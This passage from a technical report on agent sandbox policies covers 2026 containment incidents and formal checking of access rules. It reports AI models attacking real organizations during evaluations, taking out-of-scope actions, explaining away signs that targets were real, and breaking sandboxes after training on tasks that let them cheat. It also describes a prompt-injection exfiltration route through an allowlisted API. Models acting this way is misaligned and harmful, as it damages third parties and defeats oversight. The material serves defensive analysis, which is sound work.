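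AI companies have had such outages too. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter for its Gemini models led some requests to overload the filter. Customers got errors for almost two hours, until engineers restored the old configuration.

An incident database could classify the two outages of 2025 as configuration errors or as software bugs. A blank field triggered one and duplicate rows triggered the other, but the blank field would have done little harm if Google's code had checked for it. Someone comparing declarative rules with embedded ones could therefore assign both outages to either category.

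### The missing count for embedded rules

These figures don't measure whether separate policy files are safer than rules written into a program. Breach reports and firewall studies count failures of systems whose owners set the rules in a configuration. A fair comparison would also need the number of failures in similar systems with rules written into the program, and the total number of systems of each kind.

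Investigators call a missing restriction a misconfiguration if an administrator left it out of a configuration, but a vulnerability if a programmer left it out of an application. Failures of embedded rules therefore appear in the statistics as vulnerabilities. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Verizon looked for these in 12,208 organizations and found that 85% had at least one that involved access control. Some of the breaches that began with a software vulnerability were therefore probably failures of embedded access rules.

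It is unclear whether companies fix faults faster in configurations or in code. In one of Verizon's datasets, companies took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions in their cloud accounts. In another, companies with mature development practices typically took between six and seven months to fix half of the access-control flaws in their code. The two datasets cover different companies and faults, so a gap of a month or two is weak evidence that code gets fixed faster.

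How easily outsiders can find a fault also affects the count. Researchers can scan the internet for open databases, and Wool could run the same 36 tests on every firewall because the rules were in a standard format. To find a missing check inside a company's private application, someone has to read the code or attack the program. Suppose there are two groups of a thousand agents, one with policy files and one with rules embedded in the programs, and each group contains 50 dangerous faults. If investigators find 40 faults in the policy files and 10 in the programs, the policy files will look four times as dangerous, although the two groups are equally safe. The owners of the policy files would be better off, because they could repair 40 faults and the others only 10.

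A company that runs many agents could collect better data by comparing two groups that do similar work with similar access, one with policy files and one with embedded rules. It would assign agents to the groups at random, since teams that choose to write a separate policy file may be more careful about security in general. The same testers would spend equal time attacking each group, and the company would record every forbidden action that succeeded, whether the cause was a setting, a bug or both. It would then divide each group's total by the number of agents in the group and the months they had been running.

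## Containment failures reported by AI developers

No AI developer appears to have published a comparison like that, but several described individual containment failures in 2026. Their investigators traced each failure to a cause, so we can judge whether someone who read the configuration beforehand would have found the fault. In the case that involved the most developers, someone with the right information probably could have found it, but apparently nobody did for months.

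### A test environment with an open connection

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service that the rules permitted. The Decoder identifies the service as a package proxy. Inspecting the rules would not have revealed the flaw. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the escape, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. It published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

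Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model reached the internet and broke into a real organization's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers before release.

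Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a test network to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier to get out. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic's review.

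Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a run) from environments that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

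| Model | Runs | What happened to real organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model took a company's credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour, and entered a security company's infrastructure |
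| Internal research model | 1 | The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task |

When Anthropic published its July account, it had reached two of the three organizations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed anything.

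Anthropic could not look up which of its runs had internet access. It started from the runs where it believed access was possible and missed some. An accurate record of the network settings in effect during each run would have given it the full list.

### What a reader would have needed

The published accounts do not include the configuration, and they differ about what kind of mistake it contained. Anthropic calls the cause a misunderstanding in one place and a misconfiguration in another. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from August, describes internet access as "unintentionally made available", but adds that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access to the internet. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular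 CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Lahav also cited time pressure, as Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of simulations.

If Lahav's explanation is complete, the fault was an omission, like the missing `enforcement` line in the example agent's policy, so a reader would have had to notice that something was missing. It was dangerous only because the environment let traffic out unless somebody blocked it. Under default deny, the same omission would have left the models offline, as Anthropic expected them to be.

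Another possibility is that someone at Irregular thought the customer wanted internet access. A colleague could then have read every line of the configuration and approved it, because it matched its author's intention. Only someone who compared the configuration with Anthropic's prompt would have seen the contradiction.

Under either explanation, a reader who had the configuration and knew that the environment should be sealed could have found the fault. This would have taken little expertise, because the reader only had to check whether the machines could reach the internet. A general-purpose scanner could also have reported the open connection if someone had specified that the environment should be sealed.

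The two companies seem to have had no agreed specification. The closest substitute was the sentence in the prompt, which described the environment but did not control it. An auditor might have taken that sentence as evidence that the environment was sealed. Irregular now plans to work with its customers to document each exercise's setup and assumptions.

Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular has confirmed that the breaches by all four developers' models were part of the same issue. OpenAI, like Anthropic, attributed its case to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Google's Gemini reached systems at three companies in May, and a Meta model changed a real website's database in early July. Anthropic's incident was in January, so some of Irregular's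 tests had open connections over a period of about six months.

Four large developers therefore depended on an environment that none of them had configured. A customer may assume the supplier has checked the network, while the supplier may not know what each customer expects. Someone has to compare the supplier's settings with the customer's expectations, and in this arrangement each side could easily leave that to the other.

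Another fault in the Opus 4.7 incident was that Irregular had given the scenario's fictional target a name that was also a real domain name. The model attacked the real company after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. Irregular normally checks for such matches. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, who noticed that Irregular's account gives three different explanations: human oversight, a domain that was not widely known, and the risk that people register matching domains after a test is written. A more careful search would have found the domain only if it already existed, whereas a sealed environment would have made the match harmless in either case.

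### One layer of defense

Reading transcripts would have been a poor way to find the open connection. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitoring is also difficult because the models are supposed to attack things in these tests, and ordinary security tools flag both permitted and unpermitted attacks.

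The connection was presumably open throughout each affected run. It may also have been open in many runs where the model never used it, so the rate of break-ins is a poor measure of how common the misconfiguration was. Checking the network settings of a single affected environment would have been much more likely to reveal the problem than reading a thousand transcripts.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the way the environment was configured had been almost its only safeguard. Released Claude models come with classifiers, programs that block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Anthropic had left these out of the tests to measure what the models could do. It had not checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the runs in real time, and its prompts did not limit where the models could look for the hidden text. One wrong setting was therefore enough to expose other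 organizations.

Anthropic then searched its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for similar faults. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden resources. It did find that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, but their existence suggests that the cause of the Irregular case was less unusual than its consequences.

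These faults appeared while Anthropic was making a large effort to improve its security. From April, it had tightened its own systems, including by setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The effort did not extend to the evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. A company with a strict rule for its own network can still expose other people's systems through a supplier that does not apply the rule.

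Anthropic also changed its mind about how much the models contributed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had described the systems they attacked as simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and reckless in pursuing their tasks. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

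Opus 4.7 responded better to such changes, becoming much less likely to continue when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the damage, but the Mythos 5 results are a good reason not to treat prompt instructions as containment. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

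### Files that left through an approved address

In May 2026, Anthropic described a case in which files got out of Claude Cowork's sandbox even though the sandbox enforced its rules correctly. Cowork, an agent for office workers, sends its traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against an allowlist. The list includes `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork cannot work without it. But the API can also store files, and it saves them to the account that the request's API key belongs to.

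An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination address was approved.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It concluded that an entry is better understood as a grant of capability, covering every function that the agent can reach at that address. For a model's API, the difference might look like this:

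```
allow api.model.example

  ask the model a question       needed        permitted
  upload a file                  not needed    permitted
  retrieve a stored file         not needed    permitted
  any function added next year   unknown       permitted
```

Only the first line is in the configuration. A reader has to get the rest from the service's documentation, and the last line will change whenever the service's owner adds a function, even if nobody edits the allowlist.

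Someone reviewing Cowork's allowlist would have seen an address that the product needed and that belonged to its own maker. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to consider what a hostile file could do with each function of the API at that address. A checker that read only the allowlist could not have done this. A company could give a checker a catalog of what common services allow, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

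Narrower rules reduce the problem. The example agent's policy permits only POST requests to one path at the model's API, so OpenShell's proxy would refuse an upload to a different path. However, neither the host nor the path identifies the account that will receive the data, and the failure in Cowork's case depended on which account that was.

Anthropic repaired Cowork by adding a second proxy, which passes a request to the API only if it carries that virtual machine's session token. The new proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. The allowlist still has to permit the same address, so an auditor who reads it without knowing about the second proxy will overestimate what the agent can do. Before the repair, an auditor who read the allowlist would probably have underestimated what the agent could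 do.

In a security exercise in February 2026, Anthropic found excess permissions that were easier to see. One of its researchers tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's built-in defenses had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network traffic and on the files the agent can read would have prevented the theft. A reviewer can check both limits in a configuration without knowing how a particular web service works.

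Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, a settings file in somebody else's project could make Claude Code run a command as soon as a developer opened the project. The command was visible in the file, but developers often open a project in order to read its files, so the command could run before they saw it. Anthropic changed Claude Code to process a project's settings only after the user agrees. The case shows that keeping settings in a separate file has a disadvantage, because the file can come from an attacker.

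### Internet access that the evaluators wanted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 while testing agents that it had deliberately given internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The internet access was meant to let the agents download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

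In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox.

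This configuration matched AISI's intentions, so comparing the two would not have revealed the danger. The danger came from the permission itself and was easier to see than the one in Cowork's allowlist. Downloading tools does not require access to the whole internet, so a reviewer who knew the purpose of the access could have suggested limiting it to a list of download sites. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. But a short list would have made the exercise less realistic, and AISI had to weigh that against the risk.

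AISI had done so for earlier generations of models and judged the risk acceptable. It admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. The configuration had become more dangerous even though its text had not changed. A company that reuses a sandbox with a new model has the same problem, so it should review the permissions whenever the model or the configuration file changes.

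AISI also found that its setup differed from what it had intended, though in the task rather than the sandbox. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding the permitted scope. The prompt probably does not fully explain the agents' behavior, because they behaved similarly in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

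AISI discovered the activity about three days after it began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic did not find the January incident in Irregular's environment until August. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access.

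### Faults in training environments

Anthropic has reported a much larger number of faults in its training environments, although many of them may have had nothing to do with containment. During its spring freeze, it found problems in over 10% of these environments, including tasks on which a model could cheat, tasks that did not work, and misconfigurations. Anthropic gives no separate figure for each kind of problem, so the 10% is not an estimate of how often sandboxes have the wrong permissions.

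One reason for the freeze was that a fraction of Anthropic's runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach models to hide what they are thinking. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments, where messy code had accumulated over time.

Anthropic rebuilt that software, and environments and rewards must now follow an agreed specification. Reviewers can compare each environment with this specification, and Irregular's tests seem to have lacked one. The comparison helps only if people act on the results, which Anthropic's reviewers did not always do.

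Flawed training tasks may also make models harder to contain. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several publicly available Claude models did. Anthropic suspects that imperfect environments contributed to the incidents it reported in July, but doesn't consider them the only cause.

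If that is right, a mistake in a training task can affect what a model later does in a different sandbox, and a person reading that sandbox's configuration would not see the mistake. The finding is a reason to give an agent few permissions even when it has behaved well.

### Where each fault lay

The table assigns each case to whichever of the four questions about a configuration would have exposed its main fault.

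| Case | Question that would have exposed the fault | Could a reader of the configuration have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests for four developers | Does the configuration match the intention? | Probably, if the reader knew that the environment should be sealed |
| Anthropic's training environments | Mostly, does the configuration match the intention? | In some cases, by comparing it with a specification |
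| Upload through Cowork's approved address | Are the permissions safe? | Only with detailed knowledge of the API |
| Anthropic's credential exercise | Are the permissions safe? | Probably |
| AISI's open internet access | Are the permissions safe? | Yes, but the reader also had to reconsider what newer models might do |
| Claude Code acting before the user agreed | Is the enforcing software sound? | No, the fault was in the program |
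| OpenAI's July incident | Is the enforcing software sound? | No |

None of the cases clearly involves a running system that failed to enforce its rules, though Irregular's might. The published accounts do not rule out that a file required isolation but nobody had applied that rule to the test machines. If so, a reader of that file would have found nothing wrong. Only a check of the machines themselves would have found the fault whatever its cause.

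The table cannot show how often each kind of fault occurs, because the cases came to light in different ways. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure. On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its case the following month. Other developers may have had similar failures without noticing or reporting them.

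The cases are also limited to faults that reviewers missed or never looked for. If an engineer sees an open connection in a configuration and closes it before the test, there is no incident to report. The cases therefore give little indication of whether reviewers normally catch 10% of faults or 90%.

Most of the break-ins happened in tests where developers had turned off some safeguards and told models to attack computer systems. Office and programming agents work under different conditions, and Anthropic considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The configuration mistakes could more easily happen elsewhere, because any team can forget a network setting or misjudge what a permitted service allows.

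Nearly all the details come from the organizations responsible for the failures. Woodward complained that an outside reader could not test anything in Irregular's account, and Anthropic revised its explanation within six weeks. Affected parties can sometimes give their own accounts. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff, but did not reach private data.

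METR may provide a more independent account of the Anthropic incidents. By September it had signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate them for at least eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

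## Automated proof applied to the rules

A reader who compared the configuration with a statement of what it was supposed to allow could have found several of the faults that AI developers reported in 2026. People compare one rule or one example at a time, but an SMT solver can cover every possible request at once. This program decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together and gives an example if they can.

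### The example policy as two formulas

To check the example agent's network rules, someone has to write down what the policy allows and what the team intended:

```
allowed:
     (from uv     and  host = mirror.example.org)
  or (from agent  and  host = api.model.example
                  and  method = POST  and  path = /v1/messages)

intended:
     (host = mirror.example.org  and  method is GET, HEAD or OPTIONS)
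  or (host = api.model.example   and  method = POST
                                 and  path = /v1/messages)

question:  can "allowed and not intended" be true?
```

"From uv" means that uv, or a program that uv launched, sent the request. The solver answers yes and returns an example:

```
from uv,  host = mirror.example.org,  method = POST
```

The missing `enforcement` line causes this fault. The solver finds it only because the `allowed` formula puts no limit on methods for the mirror, and whoever wrote that formula had to know that the proxy, by default, logs violations without blocking them. An engineer who assumed that the proxy enforced `access: read-only` would have added the three permitted methods to `allowed`, and the solver would have reported that the policy was correct.

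Once the team adds the missing line, the limit on methods belongs in `allowed` too, and the solver reports that no unintended request exists. This result covers every host name and path, which no list of tests could do. Now suppose somebody changes the path `/v1/messages` in the policy to `/v1/*`. The last condition in `allowed` becomes "path begins with `/v1/`", and the solver finds another example:

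```
from agent,  host = api.model.example,  method = POST,  path = /v1/a
```

The address `/v1/a` probably doesn't exist. The solver has no information about the API's functions, so it returns any text that fits. A person has to realize that the same wildcard would allow an upload to `/v1/files` if the service stores files there.

The solver's answer also depends on how precisely the team states its intention. If the team had written only that the agent may contact the model's API, the solver would have accepted the wildcard. It would also have accepted Claude Cowork's allowlist, which Anthropic had thought of as a filter on destinations.

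In this small example, the stated intention is about as long as the policy, and an author could make the same mistakes in both. A separate statement is more useful when it sets a limit for many policies. A company with forty agents could write one limit, review it carefully, and check every change to every agent's policy against it.

### Zelkova and the definition of "public"

Amazon has run checks like this for years. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates the access policies of Amazon's cloud customers into formulas. Its basic check is whether one policy allows anything that another does not. Customers write the limit on what a policy may allow in the same language as the policy itself, so they don't have to learn a logical notation.

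In one of the paper's examples, the policy for a folder of course files lets everyone read everything, then denies students the exam answers. Whoever wrote the policy may have been thinking only of students and teaching assistants, but anyone else on the internet can read the answers, and the students can read the class roster. A simple checker could flag the wildcard that admits everyone, but it would also flag policies in which another rule makes the wildcard harmless, because it does not work out what the rules permit together.

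Even a single wildcard is easy to translate wrongly. Text that matches the pattern `ab*bc` must begin with `ab` and end with `bc`. The text `abc` meets both conditions but does not match, because its only `b` would have to count twice, so Zelkova adds a condition to exclude it. For patterns with more than two asterisks, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more general notation for text patterns.

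In the worst case, these questions are as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of them in under 160 milliseconds. Amazon was running it many millions of times a day in 2018, and in 2022 published a paper called *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*. These figures show that a company can practically check every change, but they don't measure how many dangerous policies the checks caught.

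Most customers would not write a formal limit themselves, so Amazon supplies one for the most common concern, that data is open to the public. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024), Amazon first extracts the accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted. The policy counts as public if it gives access to anyone outside that small set, for example through a wildcard that matches any account. Customers can turn on the protection with one click because this definition needs no information from them. But it can't be used to check whether the policy names the right parties.

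A company that has made a clear promise can also write its own limit. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how Stedi, a software company, did this because its staff must be able to prove that Stedi's own accounts can never access customer data. Stedi built a checker for its Amazon policies using Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft. A company might similarly promise that an agent can never send anything outside the company's network.

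### Summaries that people can judge

Many teams cannot state in advance everything their policy should allow. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer uses this method to summarize a policy as a short list of statements, called findings, which a person approves or rejects.

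They illustrate it with a policy that has three rules. One allows requests from network A or B, another allows requests from organization 2, and a third denies requests from network B unless they come from organization 1. Together the rules have this effect:

| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Network B** | allowed | denied | denied |
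| **Any other network** | denied | allowed | denied |

Listing the allowed squares would take five statements, and a real policy with more fields could need thousands. Access Analyzer starts with the broadest possible statement, "anyone has access", and uses Zelkova to check whether narrower statements could cover everything the policy allows. If they can, it replaces the broad statement with narrower ones and repeats the check on each. For this policy it ends with three findings:

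- Requests from network A have access.
- Requests from organization 2 have access.
- Requests from network B have access if they come from organization 1.

Every request that the policy allows falls under at least one finding, so someone who judges all the findings safe can conclude that the policy is safe. But a finding can also cover requests that the policy denies. For example, the finding about organization 2 includes its requests from network B, which the policy denies, so a reader may worry about access that doesn't exist.

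Backes and colleagues tested the method on 165 of the more complicated policies from a random sample of 1,387 in use. The policies had a median length of 91 lines. The method produced a finding in less than 430 milliseconds for every policy but one, which took about 2.3 seconds. They did not test the findings on readers, but the experiments with the permissions grid suggest that readers do much better when they can see the combined effect of the rules.

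For the example agent, the original policy would produce two findings about the network. The first is that the agent and anything it launches can post to one address at the model's API. The second is that uv and anything it launches can send any request to the package mirror. A compliance officer who had never heard of the `enforcement` setting could ask why a tool that downloads packages needs to send "any request".

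### What Cedar guarantees

Zelkova's developers had to work with a policy language that customers already used. Amazon's later language, Cedar, has an exact translation into logic, so if the solver finds no difference between two policies, they give the same result for every request that the translation covers. Any counterexample it returns is a request for which the two policies give different results. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, the solver took a fraction of a second on average to answer.

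The translation could contain a mistake, as the `ab*bc` example shows. Amazon therefore wrote a mathematical model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cedar's analysis is verified in Lean. An auditor can then rely on Lean's small proof checker instead of reading the code that translates policies. The guarantee covers the rules but not the facts the application supplies to them.

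Amazon has also adapted Cedar for agents. AgentCore, its service for running agents, lets customers draft policies in natural language. Dogwood, which Amazon introduced in August 2026, adds temporal logic to Cedar, so that a rule can depend on the agent's earlier tool calls. In October Amazon combined Dogwood with a sandbox called Strands Box. Sistla and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, could not include Strands Box in their tests because it has its own restricted shell and does not run arbitrary Linux programs.

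### Provers and policy engines for agents

Some tools apply the same methods directly to agent sandboxes. OpenShell has a check, built on Z3, of whether one policy stays within another, according to Sistla and colleagues. ShoreGuard's *Policy Prover* also uses Z3, but gives users four ready-made questions about a sandbox's active policy:

| Template | Question |
|---|---|
| `can_exfiltrate` | Can the agent send data to a destination that is not on the allowlist? |
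| `unrestricted_egress` | Does a rule open every address on an unlimited range of ports? |
| `binary_bypass` | Can a program that is not on the allowlist run? |
| `write_despite_readonly` | Can a write succeed although the root directory is read-only? |

If the answer is yes, the tool shows the program, destination or file path responsible. Users don't have to write a specification, but the templates predefine what counts as dangerous. The upload through Cowork's allowlist would have passed `can_exfiltrate` because the destination was on the list, and so would uv posting a file to the example agent's mirror.

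ShoreGuard sets a default limit of five seconds per query and warns that policies with thousands of rules may need more. If a query times out, the result is inconclusive. The prover analyzes the policy as written and does not model the running system. ShoreGuard reports no evaluation of the prover, so it is unclear how accurately the prover's formulas match the sandbox's behavior.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform for running agents in the cloud. Omega uses its policies to block actions but doesn't prove anything about the policies beforehand. Its small rule language can limit which tools an agent calls, with what arguments and how many times. A compiler turns the rules into Rego, and OPA uses them to check each message from the agent to a tool or another agent.

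The tests covered five kinds of attack, including stealing data and tricking an agent into repeating a purchase. Each test used 20 user prompts and three servers with imitation tools. Between 90% and 100% of the attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them, although stopping one kind of attack depended on the user refusing a suspicious request. Checking a message took 39.8 milliseconds on average, less than 2.5% of the time a single request to the language model took.

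The policies did not fully restore the agents' usefulness. The best of the three models made the correct tool call for 99% of tasks in normal conditions, 71.2% when its input contained a malicious instruction, and 81% when Omega's policy was also active. Bodea and colleagues wrote a policy for each kind of attack they tested. The 0% therefore shows that Rego rules can stop known attacks, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary customer would write the right rules in advance.

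Omega comes with a formal proof about attestation, which is signed evidence of the software that a machine has loaded. The proof shows that a valid report comes from a genuine copy of Omega, but it doesn't cover the compiler or whether the user's rules are sensible.

### Harmful combinations of permitted steps

Zelkova, Cedar's analysis and OpenShell's check all consider one request at a time. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed rules of this kind can prevent some harmful behavior only by banning useful work. In their example, a developer asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. If the file contains a private API key, the two steps together leak it. They observed Claude 4.5 Haiku leaking a key this way.

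Copying a file and publishing a project are both ordinary requests, and neither contains anything that a rule about single requests could flag. A solver would correctly report that both steps are permitted, and a reviewer who read that report would probably approve. A policy could block GitHub altogether, but the researchers expect that users would soon switch such a policy off.

To test the argument, Adam and colleagues recorded three sessions between a developer and an agent, each in a harmless and a harmful version. They replayed the six recordings with different protections. A sandbox with one fixed policy made the right decision in three of the six, the same as no protection. It blocked both versions of one session and allowed both versions of the other two. Their own system, which applies a new policy to each tool call, was right in all six.

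That comparison gives their system an important advantage by assuming that an "oracle" supplies the right policy each time, including whether the configuration file contains a secret. The fixed sandbox had no such help. Six recordings are also too few to estimate how often either approach would fail. But the GitHub example still holds, because the permitted steps are identical in both versions and only the contents of the file differ.

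### Rules that keep track of data

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses such combinations with a single policy that remembers where data came from. It gives each file a label, such as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. When the agent copies a file, the label goes with the copy. Suppose a company's inventory is Sensitive, and only Public files may leave:

```
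1.  upload report.txt                    allowed: report.txt is Public
2.  copy inventory.csv to report.txt     allowed: report.txt becomes Sensitive
3.  upload report.txt                    denied
```

The upload commands are identical, so a rule without memory would have to treat them alike. In the GitHub example, Tether could likewise allow the harmless configuration file and block the one containing the key, if someone had labeled that file as secret.

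A Python script can contain anything, so Tether cannot determine a command's effects from its text. Instead, it runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing traffic at a proxy. It then converts these records into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

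The researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model judges each command. They tested auto mode with its normal instructions and again with Tether's policy added.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
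| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

These results exclude runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not analyze in detail. They also exclude attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, such as putting malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. By the researchers' count, 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other would need a language model to inspect the content. The researchers had also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so it might do worse on new tasks.

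A false alarm rate of 4.7% could still be a burden. If one task in a thousand were an attack, 10,000 tasks would include 10 attacks, and Tether would stop about 470 harmless runs. Some of those stops would be reasonable, since most of the false alarms in the test were unrequested edits to protected files. Others came from commands such as `grep -r`, which searches every file in a folder, because Tether assumes that the agent has learned the contents of any secret file in that folder.

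Sistla and colleagues say that the tracing program slowed their experiments significantly, but they give no figure for the overhead. They say a faster program could replace it.

### What memory does to the proof

With Cedar, a solver has to consider every possible request, but with Tether it also has to consider the order of the agent's actions, and there is no limit to how many the agent can take. Checking all sequences of ten actions would miss a leak that needs eleven. The file labels are also a table that the agent's actions can change, much like the access matrix for which Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no general method of checking exists.

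Sistla and colleagues instead prove that no single action can break a property. For example, one property is that Secret data never enters the agent's working memory. The agent starts with no Secret data in memory, and only two of the eleven kinds of action add data to it: reading a file and receiving data from the network. The policy allows these only if the data's label is Sensitive or lower. The property therefore holds after one action and, by the same reasoning, after any number of actions.

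The proof also has to show that Secret data keeps its label when the agent copies it. The researchers proved seven such properties for their 24 rules, including that Secret data never leaves the local machine or network. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean checked them, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the model.

With this method, the language model may find neither a proof nor a sequence of actions that breaks the property, in which case the team learns nothing about whether the policy is safe. Cedar's translation into logic avoids that uncertainty for questions about single requests, although a solver may take a long time to answer them.

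Rules with memory are also harder for people to inspect. Someone reading the example agent's policy can work out whether it permits an upload to a given address. Under Tether, the answer depends on everything the agent has already done, so no list of findings produced before the session could give a yes or no. The seven properties partly make up for this. An auditor can read "Secret data stays local" and the result of the check without following all 24 rules, but the result holds only if the labels are right.

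The proofs also cover only the eleven kinds of action, and they assume that Tether correctly records what each command did. When the researchers had an AI agent attack early versions of Tether, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because Tether overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name. The success rate fell to zero over three rounds of repairs. The team found those faults through attacks and automated testing, because a proof about the policy could not have revealed them.

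### Where the specification comes from

Every check described so far needs someone to state what the agent may do, and most organizations do this in ordinary language. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a system that translates such instructions into Cedar. One language model writes the rules. Cedar's own tools then reject rules with invalid syntax, unknown names or contradictions, and another language model judges whether the rules match the original text. Failed attempts go back to the first model with comments.

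Mondl and colleagues tried it on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had created the policy with help from GPT-5.2 and written checks by hand for 23 of its rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agents through the Cedar rules. Even in ordinary tasks with the hand-written checks active, Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record.

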